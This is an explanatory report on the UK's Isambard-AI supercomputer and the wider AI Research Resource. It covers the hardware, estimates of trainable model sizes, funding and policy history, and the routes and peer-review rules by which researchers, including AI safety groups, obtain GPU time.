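# Isambard-AI and public computing power for AI safety research in UK universities

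## What is Isambard-AI, and how large a model can it train?

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer on a science park at the edge of Bristol, England. The British government paid for it, and the University of Bristol runs it. Researchers and companies across the United Kingdom can use it for free once a public body has approved their project. It contains 5,448 chips of the kind developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the full machine opened to users in the summer of 2025. In November 2026 it ranked 15th on the TOP500, an international ranking of supercomputers by measured speed, down from 11th a year earlier, as Salmon (2026) notes in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*.

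The team that designed Isambard-AI included "AI safety and trustworthiness research" among its mission areas from the start (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). AI safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train or alter a model, run it many times and measure what it does, and each of these steps uses processing power, or compute.

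### Who pays for it, who runs it, and its sister machines

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded Isambard-AI, and the money reached the University of Bristol through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. DSIT's role has since passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, puts the sum at £225 million. The university's Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) is responsible for the machine. The government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, lists the university as the operator but does not identify a legal owner.

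Isambard-AI is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's set of publicly funded AI supercomputers. The other original member is Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. It has 1,024 Intel chips with 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, according to UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025). Dawn is much slower than Isambard-AI and was 117th in the November 2026 ranking.

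Cambridge has since gained a second machine, Zenith. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity there sixfold with AMD's MI355X chips (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026), and Zenith has now launched (ServerNews, *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*). Each of its chips has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as a GPU in Bristol, but the partners had not published a full specification at launch, so a precise comparison with Isambard-AI is not yet possible. Cambridge will also operate Sunrise, a separate system that is funded by the energy department and belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority (ITPro, *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition*).

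AIRR therefore runs on chips from three manufacturers. A research group that has written software for one manufacturer's chips usually has to adapt it somewhat before running it on another's.

### The hardware

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. This makes it useful for computer games and for training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Isambard-AI uses NVIDIA's GH200, a "superchip" that joins one H100 GPU to one conventional processor (CPU) with 72 cores. Each superchip therefore counts as one GPU. Researchers apply for time in GPU hours, and one GPU hour is the use of one superchip for an hour.

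Each node has four superchips. There are 1,362 nodes, 42 from a small first phase that arrived in March 2024 and 1,320 from the main installation. Each GPU has 96 GB of its own fast memory, or 384 GB per node, and BriCS's *System Specifications* list a further 460 GB of usable memory per node attached to the CPUs. A program can address both kinds as a single pool, but NVIDIA's data sheet lists speeds of up to 4 terabytes a second for the GPU's memory and up to about half a terabyte a second for the CPU's, so a model is best kept in GPU memory when it fits.

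A model too large for one node has to be spread over several, and the chips then exchange intermediate results throughout the training run. Each superchip has its own connection to HPE's Slingshot network for this, running at 200 gigabits a second. That is 25 gigabytes a second, compared with a total of up to 900 between the CPU and GPU on the same superchip. Engineers write training software to limit traffic over the slower link, and how well they succeed partly determines how much of the chips' speed a project gets.

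The machine has two flash storage systems. The larger holds about 20 petabytes. It supplies training data to the chips and stores checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model that let a run restart after a fault. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected it to write data at up to 1,980 gigabytes a second. The smaller system holds about 3.5 petabytes and is for groups, such as medical researchers, that need to keep their data separate from other users' data.

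The power supply limited Isambard-AI's size. The university had 5 megawatts available at the site, and HPE and NVIDIA fitted in as many superchips as they could under that limit. BriCS now caps each superchip at 660 watts, although NVIDIA's design allows up to 1,000, which works out at about 3.6 megawatts for all of them at full load. A mixture of water and coolant runs in a closed loop past the chips and carries the heat outdoors. The liquid can enter at up to 32°C, and in Bristol's climate the designers expected to do without chillers 98% of the time. University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* puts the extra energy for cooling at about 6% of what the computer uses, compared with 90 to 100% for traditional air-cooled supercomputers. Liquid cooling also allows the chips to be packed densely. The main installation has 440 GPUs in each of twelve cabinets, and the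 data centre with all its plant had to fit into about 550 square metres of car park.

### Running work on it

On a traditional supercomputer, users log in through a command line and submit a script to a queue. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected that many AI researchers would come from using commercial cloud services and find this strange. So they planned for access through a web browser, typically in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results.

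According to BriCS's *How Isambard works*, a user can now submit a batch job and log out, open an interactive session on a node, or start a notebook in the browser. Batch jobs are still the most common of the three, though the designers expected less use of them. All three go through the same scheduling program, Slurm, so a researcher who opens a notebook when the machine is full has to wait for a free GPU. The minimum request is one GPU.

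Each project starts with a fixed allocation, which BriCS measures in node hours. One GPU hour counts as a quarter of a node hour, and unused hours lapse when the project ends. Isambard-AI has Arm CPUs, which cannot run software compiled for the more common x86 processors. Groups moving from their own servers or the cloud may therefore have to rebuild their programs before their first experiment.

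### What the 21 exaFLOP/s headline counts

Nearly every description of Isambard-AI includes the figure "over 21 exaflops of AI performance". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a machine. One exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸, or a billion billion, operations a second.

The headline figure is the number of chips multiplied by the highest speed on NVIDIA's data sheet. Each superchip is rated at 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations a second), so 5,448 of them give 21.6 exaFLOP/s. That rating applies only to numbers stored in 8 bits, and the data sheet marks it with an asterisk and the words "with sparsity". With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero, which doubles its rated speed if half of the model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. Models in ordinary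 training don't have that pattern, so their calculations are dense, and the rating for dense 8-bit work is half as high.

It halves again at 16 bits, the precision developers use for most ordinary training because rounding errors in 8-bit numbers can spoil the result. Some developers do part of their training in 8 bits, and their ceiling lies between the second and third rows below.

| Type of calculation | One GH200 (teraFLOP/s) | All 5,448 (exaFLOP/s) |
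|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 21.6 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit, dense | 990 | 5.4 |

*Speeds per superchip from NVIDIA; totals by arithmetic.*

The realistic peak for training is therefore about 5.4 exaFLOP/s, a quarter of the headline figure. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* gives 216 petaFLOP/s, or 0.216 exaFLOP/s, on Linpack, a test that uses 64-bit numbers. Physical simulations such as climate models often need that precision, but AI training does not. The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, so Isambard-AI's 15th place is only a rough guide to how it compares with other machines for AI.

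### How much of the peak a training run gets

No training run keeps the chips calculating at full speed, because they spend some of the time waiting for data from memory, results from other nodes and restarts after faults. Engineers measure how much of the chips' capacity a run uses with model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of operations strictly needed to train the model divided by the number the chips could have performed in the same time.

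Reported values differ by a factor of two. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on H100s, the same GPU as in the GH200. The technical report for the language model *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of 21% and a best of 31% on the older A100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on a newer NVIDIA chip, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Meta's result came from an experienced company team, so a university group should expect a lower value on its first attempt.

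The nearest comparison for Isambard-AI is the training run of Apertus, a language model trained at the Swiss national supercomputing centre on the same family of Grace-Hopper superchips, under the same 660-watt cap. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training of its largest version at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU hours. Dividing the two gives 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour, or about 32% of the dense 16-bit peak. This is somewhat too high, because the 6 million hours omit failures and downtime. The Apertus team also estimated that, with overheads included and everything in working order, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU hours, which lowers the rate to 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU hour, or 21% of peak.

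### From GPU hours to model size

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of general writing. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, such as by teaching it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. Pre-training EngGPT2 took roughly 235,000 GPU hours, the stages in between took another 14,000, and post-training took about 4,000. The size of model that a given award of GPU time can produce from scratch therefore depends almost entirely on pre-training.

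The following example is arithmetic throughout, and it takes the favourable assumption of 40% utilisation. At a dense 16-bit peak of 990 teraFLOP/s, one GPU hour yields

990 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The cost of pre-training depends on two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and the other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words on which it trains. The usual approximation is

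training cost in FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it. The Beam team uses the same formula but counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, because in some models a large part is idle at any moment. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 7% of the Apertus team's own more detailed estimate.

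The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, so estimating model size also requires an assumption about the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter, which makes the compute required 120 times the square of the number of parameters.

A newcomer can get at most 10,000 GPU hours through AIRR's entry-level route, which yields 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives a model of about 11 billion parameters, trained on some 220 billion tokens. An allocation of 1.4 million GPU hours yields 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 130 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. The larger allocation provides 140 times as much compute, but the model is only twelve times as large because a larger model also needs more training text.

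Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs provide about 47.7 million GPU hours a year (5,448 × 8,760). If a single project used all of those hours, with no idle time, it could train a model of around 750 billion parameters, by the same formula.

These sizes are sensitive to the assumptions, which Apertus's training suggests are generous. Its developers used more than 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the rule of thumb. Developers often do this deliberately, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. The last column of the table shows the model sizes that the same GPU hours allow at Apertus's ratio of tokens to parameters and its 21% utilisation.

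| GPU hours | Parameters at 40% utilisation, 20 tokens each | Parameters under Apertus's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 1.4 million | 130 billion | 29 billion |
| 47.7 million (whole machine, one year) | 750 billion | 170 billion |

*All model sizes are arithmetic.*

The Apertus team estimates that training their 70-billion-parameter model takes 8.8 million GPU hours. At that figure, Isambard-AI could train a copy in about 68 days, but no one else could use the machine during that time.

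### Failed runs, repeats, queues and memory

The example assumes a single run that works the first time. In practice, some runs crash, and others finish but turn out to contain a mistake. Even when a checkpoint saves most of the work, restarting loses some computing time, as the drop from 21 to 18% in Beam's figures shows.

For research, the larger omission is probably the need for repeated training runs. A company building a product needs one good model, but a scientist testing whether a change in training makes a model safer needs at least two, one with the change and one without, and preferably several of each to rule out chance. Dividing 10,000 GPU hours among ten runs leaves 1,000 hours for each, which is enough to train a model of about 3.4 billion parameters under the first set of assumptions and less than 1 billion under the second.

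A project with a budget of GPU hours may also have to wait for GPUs to become free. Olson reports that the machine runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a small buffer to keep queues short. A project that spreads 10,000 GPU hours evenly over three months uses fewer than five GPUs at a time, which is easy to schedule. A project with 1.4 million GPU hours would need about 1,000 GPUs, nearly a fifth of the machine, for eight weeks, and a job of that size cannot start until enough nodes are free at the same time.

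Memory also sets a minimum number of GPUs, however long the training run. During training, the GPUs have to store the parameters, the corrections to them and several running averages. Engineers commonly estimate that this takes 16 bytes per parameter. The 11-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 176 GB, too much for one GPU with 96 GB. The 130-billion-parameter model needs about 2.1 terabytes, or at least 22 GPUs spread over six nodes, not counting the memory for intermediate results.

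Safety researchers can avoid much of this computation because many of their questions do not require a new model. They can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone may download, inspect and change, and use their GPU hours for post-training or inference. Going by EngGPT2's figures, 10,000 GPU hours would be enough to complete the post-training of such a model twice, and those hours would be on faster chips than EngGPT2 used. The split between training and inference depends on the method. In some kinds of post-training, including Beam's, the model generates answers and then learns from them, so some of the GPU time goes to inference, and the chips that do the training may have to wait for the answers.

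Inference needs far less memory than training, about 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits. A single node can therefore hold a model of up to roughly 190 billion parameters, or fewer once its working data is included, and a trillion-parameter model would fit on six nodes. This means a university group with a modest award can study a much larger model on Isambard-AI than it could train there.

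## Why did the government build it, and what expansion is planned?

The plan for Isambard-AI followed several official reviews that found British researchers short of computing power. The UK's national supercomputer at the time was ARCHER2, a University of Edinburgh machine that scientists use mainly for modelling and simulation. It opened in November 2021, 18 months late, as the 22nd fastest computer in the world. The National Audit Office calculates in *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that it would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time. By early 2026 it had fallen to 88th.

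### Two machines, both announced in 2023

In June 2022 the government announced the Future of Compute Review, an inquiry by independent experts. Its call for evidence, quoted in The Stack's *HMG wants your views on the "future of compute"*, linked computing power to the ambition of making the UK "a science and technology superpower". In its March 2023 report, the panel recommended that the government start building an exascale supercomputer immediately and have it working by 2026, because the United States and China already had such machines and British research would suffer without one.

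Exascale means at least one exaFLOP/s, about 50 times the speed of ARCHER2. The term normally refers to calculations with 64-bit numbers. Isambard-AI reaches 0.216 exaFLOP/s on that measure, so it is not the exascale machine that the panel wanted.

In March 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for AIRR. The Chancellor also promised £900 million for exascale computing and AI in that month's Budget, according to a timeline by Mark Parsons, director of EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre.

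In September 2023 the government announced that Bristol would host the AI machine. University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* (2025) attributes the choice to the university's long record in AI research and its expertise in supercomputing. A month later the government confirmed Edinburgh as the site of the exascale machine. The two projects were for different kinds of work. DSIT and UKRI believe researchers need some supercomputers for simulation and others designed for AI.

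The UK government tripled AIRR's funding to £300 million on 1 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI, opened at Bletchley Park. The government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* presented the computers as part of Britain's response to those risks. Isambard-AI received £225 million of the total. The same announcement added Dawn, the Cambridge machine, to the programme. Three years later, Salmon put the cost of AIRR's initial stage at £250 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

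### Construction in Bristol and cancellation in Edinburgh

The plan announced at Bletchley was for both AIRR machines to be running from summer 2024. Isambard-AI's first phase, with 168 superchips, arrived in March of that year. In July 2024 the main installation was still under construction and Dawn offered only limited early access, on about 400 of its chips, according to a parliamentary answer by the AI minister (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, switched on the full Bristol machine on 17 July 2025.

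Isambard-AI was completed about a year later than announced, but still quickly for a public project of its size. The University of Bristol says that such work usually takes four to five years and that its team finished in under two. Salmon reports that London Economics, which evaluated AIRR for BIST, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". The delay therefore seems to be due more to an over-ambitious date set in 2023 than to slow building.

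A Labour government replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and by August it had shelved the exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh. The National Audit Office gives the reason as "short-term affordability challenges". Under the Haldane principle, British ministers normally leave the choice of individual research projects to expert reviewers, but the convention allows them a role in decisions on large facilities. A national supercomputer is therefore more exposed to a change of government than an ordinary research grant.

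The two parties then argued at length, according to Salmon, over whether the previous government had ever allocated the money. The Conservatives seem to have promised it publicly before officials had approved the business case for spending it, which would allow each side to claim that it was right. On Parsons's timeline, UKRI began its formal approvals in March 2023, and the Edinburgh team submitted a grant application that October. The auditors describe what the government cancelled in 2024 as a "proposal", which suggests that the approval process was never completed, but they do not rule on the dispute.

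The cancellation left the country without a successor to ARCHER2, which was due to close in 2026. An EPCC staff member wrote for Universities Scotland that EPCC had feared there would be no national supercomputer. The government reversed course on 11 June 2025, when DSIT's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* (2025) announced a new machine for Edinburgh.

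The £750 million is an upper limit that covers construction, five years of operation and a reserve for overruns. It is about ten times what ARCHER2 cost to build and maintain, partly because the new system could use up to eight times as much electricity. Even so, the National Audit Office expects the system to reach exascale speed only in the best case.

It is due to be switched on in December 2027 and to open to researchers in early 2028. That date depends on a 30-megawatt grid connection that the University of Edinburgh had already paid for, since a new one can take several years. ARCHER2 is due to close in November 2026, so the auditors expected a gap of at least 13 months between the two machines. UKRI hopes to reduce the effect of the gap with smaller machines led by Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London. These were due to open in autumn 2026, according to Data-Driven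 Innovation's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower*.

The new Edinburgh computer will have GPUs and be able to run AI work, but it is not part of AIRR and is mainly for very large simulations. Isambard-AI and its possible successors matter more to AI safety researchers.

### How the stated purpose changed

The government put safety first in its Bletchley announcement. It said that AIRR "helps researchers discover how to make the most advanced models of AI safe". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that the investment would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety". The government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a forerunner of AISI, priority access, and listed drug discovery and clean energy as further benefits.

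A year later Kyle told peers that the department that paid for the machines was "shifting its focus" towards economic growth, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). He was talking about the whole department, not supercomputers in particular, but the documents on computing that followed also emphasise growth.

The main source is DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which the government published on the day it launched Isambard-AI. Kyle's foreword calls compute "a critical enabler of scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness, and sovereign capability". The university's launch announcement, published the same day, opens with cancer diagnosis and clean energy. It does not discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and the closest it comes is a reference to "responsible and cutting-edge AI development".

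The Roadmap still guarantees AISI a share of AIRR's capacity and describes its safety work as critical. But AI safety is not among DSIT's examples of scientific missions that AIRR should support, which are engineering biology, nuclear fusion, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. In 2023 the government presented safety as a main reason for building AIRR, but by 2025 safety was mostly the responsibility of AISI, which had its own allocation. The later policy text therefore gives university safety groups less support than the earlier one for arguing that their work is a national priority.

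The emphasis on growth continued in 2026. Narayan told Parliament in March that more compute would "accelerate innovation, drive economic growth and better support our public services". BIST has since published a report on the economic return from public spending on AI compute, and Salmon gives its central estimate as £6 for every £1 spent. That estimate deserves some caution. The National Audit Office accepts that research spending generally leads to good outcomes, but warns that the benefits of any individual proposal are much harder to predict, and especially hard to express in money.

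The Roadmap uses "sovereignty" to mean the ability to protect sensitive data, direct computing power towards national priorities and withstand disruption to foreign supplies. Such disruption became a more practical concern in June 2026, when, as Olson recounts, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. She also points out that Isambard-AI's chips come from an American company, which limits its claim to sovereignty.

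The 2022 review started from national strength in science and technology, not safety. Safety became prominent around the Bletchley summit, when the government hosted the world's first major meeting on AI safety. The later documents return in part to the earlier reasoning.

### The twentyfold target

The government's expansion plan starts from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. In June the Prime Minister promised £1 billion of extra funding to increase the country's AI compute twentyfold, according to WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). A month later the Roadmap turned this into a target for AIRR of 420 "AI ExaFLOPS" by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. Planned public spending on compute, including the money for Edinburgh, is up to £2 billion. Annual investment rises over the period and should pass £300 million in 2029, so much of the new capacity may arrive late in the decade.

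The target is imprecise because DSIT does not specify how many bits each number in the calculations has. Its starting figure of 21 exaFLOP/s matches the headline speed for Isambard-AI, which is four times the machine's peak for ordinary 16-bit training. At the same ratio, 420 exaFLOP/s would correspond to about 105 exaFLOP/s for 16-bit training. Some newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at still higher rated speeds. If officials counted those speeds, AIRR could reach the target with a much smaller increase in speed for most training runs.

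The budget also assumes that computing power will become much cheaper. Isambard-AI cost £225 million for 21.6 headline exaFLOP/s, or about £10 million for each. Another 399 at that price would cost roughly £4.2 billion, about four times the sum in the Roadmap. (This is arithmetic, and it is rough, since the £225 million paid for a complete facility and the new money may have to cover running costs.)

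A fall in price of that size is plausible. The University of Bristol puts the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn at 23 AI exaFLOP/s, which leaves about 2 for Dawn. The £36 million expansion in Cambridge was meant to increase capacity there sixfold, to about 12, which works out at about £3.6 million for each additional exaFLOP/s. On these figures, AIRR would have about 33 in total, or 8% of the 2030 target.

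For the rest, the Roadmap proposes a mixture of dedicated supercomputers and rented commercial cloud capacity. The supercomputers would train large models, while cloud services would suit inference, smaller jobs and sudden rises in demand. DSIT also wants to use several chip suppliers and reserve part of AIRR for unproven hardware. Private partners might design, build and possibly operate some of the new systems. The trade body techUK welcomed this direction but complained of "a lack of detail" on how the government would bring the country's scattered people and infrastructure together.

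### What is running, funded and proposed

By December 2026 the projects had reached very different stages.

| Project | Public money | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | Running |
| Dawn, Cambridge | Part of the first AIRR package | Running |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | Launched |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh (outside AIRR) | Up to £750 million, with five years' operation | Funded, due on in December 2027 |
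| AIRR expansion to 2030 | Over £1 billion | Money pledged, most capacity still to come |
| Cloud capacity for AIRR | Within the AIRR expansion | Planned, with no contract apparently announced |
| Larger machine, Bristol | None so far | Proposed by the university |

Zenith is AIRR's only new machine since the Roadmap. The government expected the extra computing power in spring 2026, according to ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers*, but Narayan's answer of 27 April still listed only the original chips in Bristol and Cambridge. AIRR therefore did not grow in the first nine months of the five-year plan.

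The Roadmap also said the government would "commence procurement" of cloud computing. This could have been the quickest way to add capacity, because the providers already have the buildings, power and chips. There is no public evidence that researchers can yet use AIRR time on a commercial cloud.

Bristol is bidding to build a bigger version of Isambard-AI in the field opposite the present one. Olson reports that the team has secured access to ten times as much electrical power, which would be about 50 megawatts if the comparison is with the 5 megawatts available to the current machine. This may remove one of the slowest steps, because new grid connections take a long time. But the university still needs the government to pay for the computer, and the government has not publicly committed to doing so.

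Funded projects can also be cancelled. In December 2025 UKRI dropped four research infrastructure projects that it had approved and publicly announced, because its budget for the next four years was too small, according to the National Audit Office. None was a supercomputer, and they had received only relatively small sums for preliminary work.

Andy Burnham's government disbanded DSIT, the department behind the Roadmap, in July 2026, and members of the House of Lords pressed ministers to clarify funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). BIST inherited the twentyfold target, and most of the spending on it is still to come.

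### A falling rank and a new inquiry

Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world on the TOP500 list when it launched in July 2025, and was still 11th that November. A year later it was 15th, and Dawn had fallen from 92nd to 117th. They fell because other countries and companies had installed faster computers and the government had not added to either system. Their true positions may be lower, because operators submit results voluntarily and some of the fastest machines may be missing from the list.

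A drop of four places in a year is ordinary for a supercomputer, and much less steep than Dawn's, but it shows how quickly a single large purchase loses value. The National Audit Office notes that supercomputers often need replacing after around five years, as suppliers stop supporting them and newer systems overtake them. If that holds for Isambard-AI, it will need replacing in about 2030, when the twentyfold target is due. Some of the planned new capacity would then replace Isambard-AI's.

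The Lords committee that questioned Kyle in 2024 announced an inquiry into UK computing infrastructure on 23 November 2026 and scheduled its first hearing for the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the committee will ask whether Britain's main problem is a shortage of machines or difficulty getting access to those that exist. Better access to existing machines might help universities sooner than a new supercomputer would.

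The committee will also consider whether the government's programmes are sufficient, how public machines should complement commercial services, and what "sovereign" capability in AI should mean. Much of the inquiry concerns private data centres, including electricity prices, grid connections and whether companies will build what they have announced. The committee is accepting written evidence until 15 January 2027. It cannot commit money to AIRR or to Bristol's larger machine.

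## How does a university researcher get time on it?

BriCS runs Isambard-AI but cannot give researchers time on it. BIST and UKRI allocate most of the time, and applicants send them proposals through the AIRRPortal website. Williams (2025), in *The Isambards*, puts the University of Bristol's own allocation at 5%. Researchers who work with AISI may also get time from its separate share.

The UKRI routes award GPU hours and no money. They differ in size and in who may apply, and most of them have closed.

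| Route | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Open to | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Universities, companies, charities and others | Open |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium businesses | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | As Gateway, but academic leads must be lecturers or equivalent | Closed |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | As Innovator | Closed |
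| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | As Innovator | Closed |
| Sovereign AI call for researchers | Unspecified | Short projects | Universities and public research bodies | Closed |
| University of Bristol share | 4,000 to start with | 1 year | Bristol staff | Open |

The government's *AI Research Resource* page lists only Gateway and Rapid Access as current UKRI routes. A university researcher outside Bristol can therefore apply to UKRI for at most 10,000 GPU hours at a time. No successor to the larger calls appears to have been announced.

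### Gateway and the other small routes

Gateway is for newcomers to AI supercomputers and for groups that want to test their software before asking for more time. BriCS offers no separate test access, so a group that doesn't know whether its programs will run on Arm processors has to use Gateway hours to find out. Under UKRI's current rules (*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*), applicants choose between Isambard-AI and Zenith, which replaced Dawn on this route in October 2026. The project lead needs a contract that outlasts the project but does not have to be a lecturer. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%.

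Getting a Gateway award has become harder. In November 2025 UKRI asked only whether a project was in scope, would benefit from AIRR and raised any compliance concerns, and it aimed to give successful applicants access within two months. It now awards time every fortnight and estimates a wait of one month, but each batch has limited hours. A member of the UKRI and BIST team sorts the applications into three tiers. If there aren't enough hours for everyone in the top tier, UKRI draws lots, with priority for applicants who have never used AIRR. Anyone who misses out has to apply again. This fits a finding from the London Economics evaluation, reported by Salmon, that the machines' capacity is starting to limit demand.

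Rapid Access gives businesses twice as many hours with less competition. UKRI reviews those applications weekly and aims to provide access within two weeks. Universities were also ineligible for a trial of commercial cloud computing in July 2026. The *Cloud access call* was open for one week and offered about 20 small and medium businesses up to £400,000 of cloud credits each.

Bristol's own staff have an easier route. The University of Bristol accepts any type of research, normally decides within a week, and starts each project with 1,000 node hours, or 4,000 GPU hours. BriCS's *Applying for Access* calls these awards "considerably smaller" than Gateway's. The initial award is, but a project can request five top-ups of 500 node hours in a year, which would bring its total to 14,000 GPU hours. Postdoctoral researchers can co-lead a project but not lead one, and students can join a project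 their supervisor leads.

### The larger calls

The Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that mainly supports start-ups, ran the first call for researchers to use the full machine. The call opened on 30 June 2025 and closed on 7 July, according to the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). An independent panel of AI researchers judged applicants' answers to 17 questions. Applicants had to show that they had already done frontier AI research on GPUs and that a shortage of compute, not expertise, was holding them back. Sovereign AI's current offer is for start-ups, which can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

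UKRI opened two larger routes later that year. AI for Science had 8 million GPU hours to allocate across Isambard-AI and Dawn. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* limited it to five fields (materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies) plus "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". Two appointed experts reviewed each proposal. The deadline was 21 December 2025, according to *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre in Cambridge.

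Innovator was smaller, with a budget of 2 million GPU hours, but covered a much wider range of subjects. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* invited work on new algorithms, AI-assisted research methods, data and early-stage products. UKRI expected applicants to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award already. If they had not, the first month was a trial, and UKRI held back the full award until they had shown that their work could run at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU hours. In November 2025 UKRI set a deadline of 16 January 2026 and planned to have two experts review each proposal. In December it revised the timetable and replaced the experts with distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals.

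AI Open Access merged the two routes in 2026. It covered the same scientific fields as AI for Science and took over Innovator's topics under the heading "AI for scientific discovery". It offered 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI alone, about a sixth of what the machine can provide in a year. That is enough for 160 projects of the smallest permitted size, or five of the largest. The call closed on 17 July 2026, and the earliest projects could start on 24 August.

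### How UKRI judged AI Open Access proposals

Each applicant wrote answers to a set of scored questions. The four criteria, as the government's *AI open access call* sets them out, were:

- alignment with a priority area, and credible research outcomes
- ambition, novelty, or an opportunity that would not exist without AIRR
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that the research now depends on having more of them
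- attention to ethical issues and responsible research

UKRI first removed proposals that were ineligible or outside the call's remit. It then sent each applicant up to five other proposals to review, including both large and small requests. Reviewers had three to four weeks to give each proposal one to five stars and write comments, which UKRI passed on to the applicants unedited. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) recommends at least 250 words per review and forbids the use of generative AI, because the proposals are confidential. UKRI automatically rejected the proposal of anyone who did not return their reviews on time.

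Applicants who review each other's proposals could mark down their competitors. To prevent this, UKRI divided the proposals into pools, gave each pool its own share of the 8 million hours, and had applicants review proposals from outside their own pool. Any hours freed by an unfairly low score would go to other proposals in the pool being reviewed, so the reviewer's own chances would not change. The rules for the Innovator trial, UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), also prevented two applicants from the same institution from reviewing each other. Reviewers who gave consistently low scores without justification risked losing their own place in the competition.

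UKRI then placed the proposals in three tiers and gave time to the top tier first. If a pool has 4 million GPU hours and the top-tier projects need 3 million, they all get their time, and UKRI draws lots among the middle tier for the remaining million. If the top-tier projects need 6 million, UKRI draws lots among them and the middle tier gets nothing. UKRI calls this partial randomisation, because only proposals that have passed a quality threshold enter the draw. The published rules do not specify how the draw treats proposals of different sizes, which matters when one project can ask for 28 times as much as another.

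A team from UKRI and BIST made the final decision. The guidance does not set out when the team may depart from the result of the reviews and the lottery, so it is hard to tell how much discretion officials had.

### Does distributed peer review choose well?

The main argument for distributed peer review is that it provides one reviewer for every applicant, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. A funder that appoints a panel has to find suitable experts, persuade them to help and wait until they have read everything. Panel members who allocate telescope time often have to read about 70 proposals each, according to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*.

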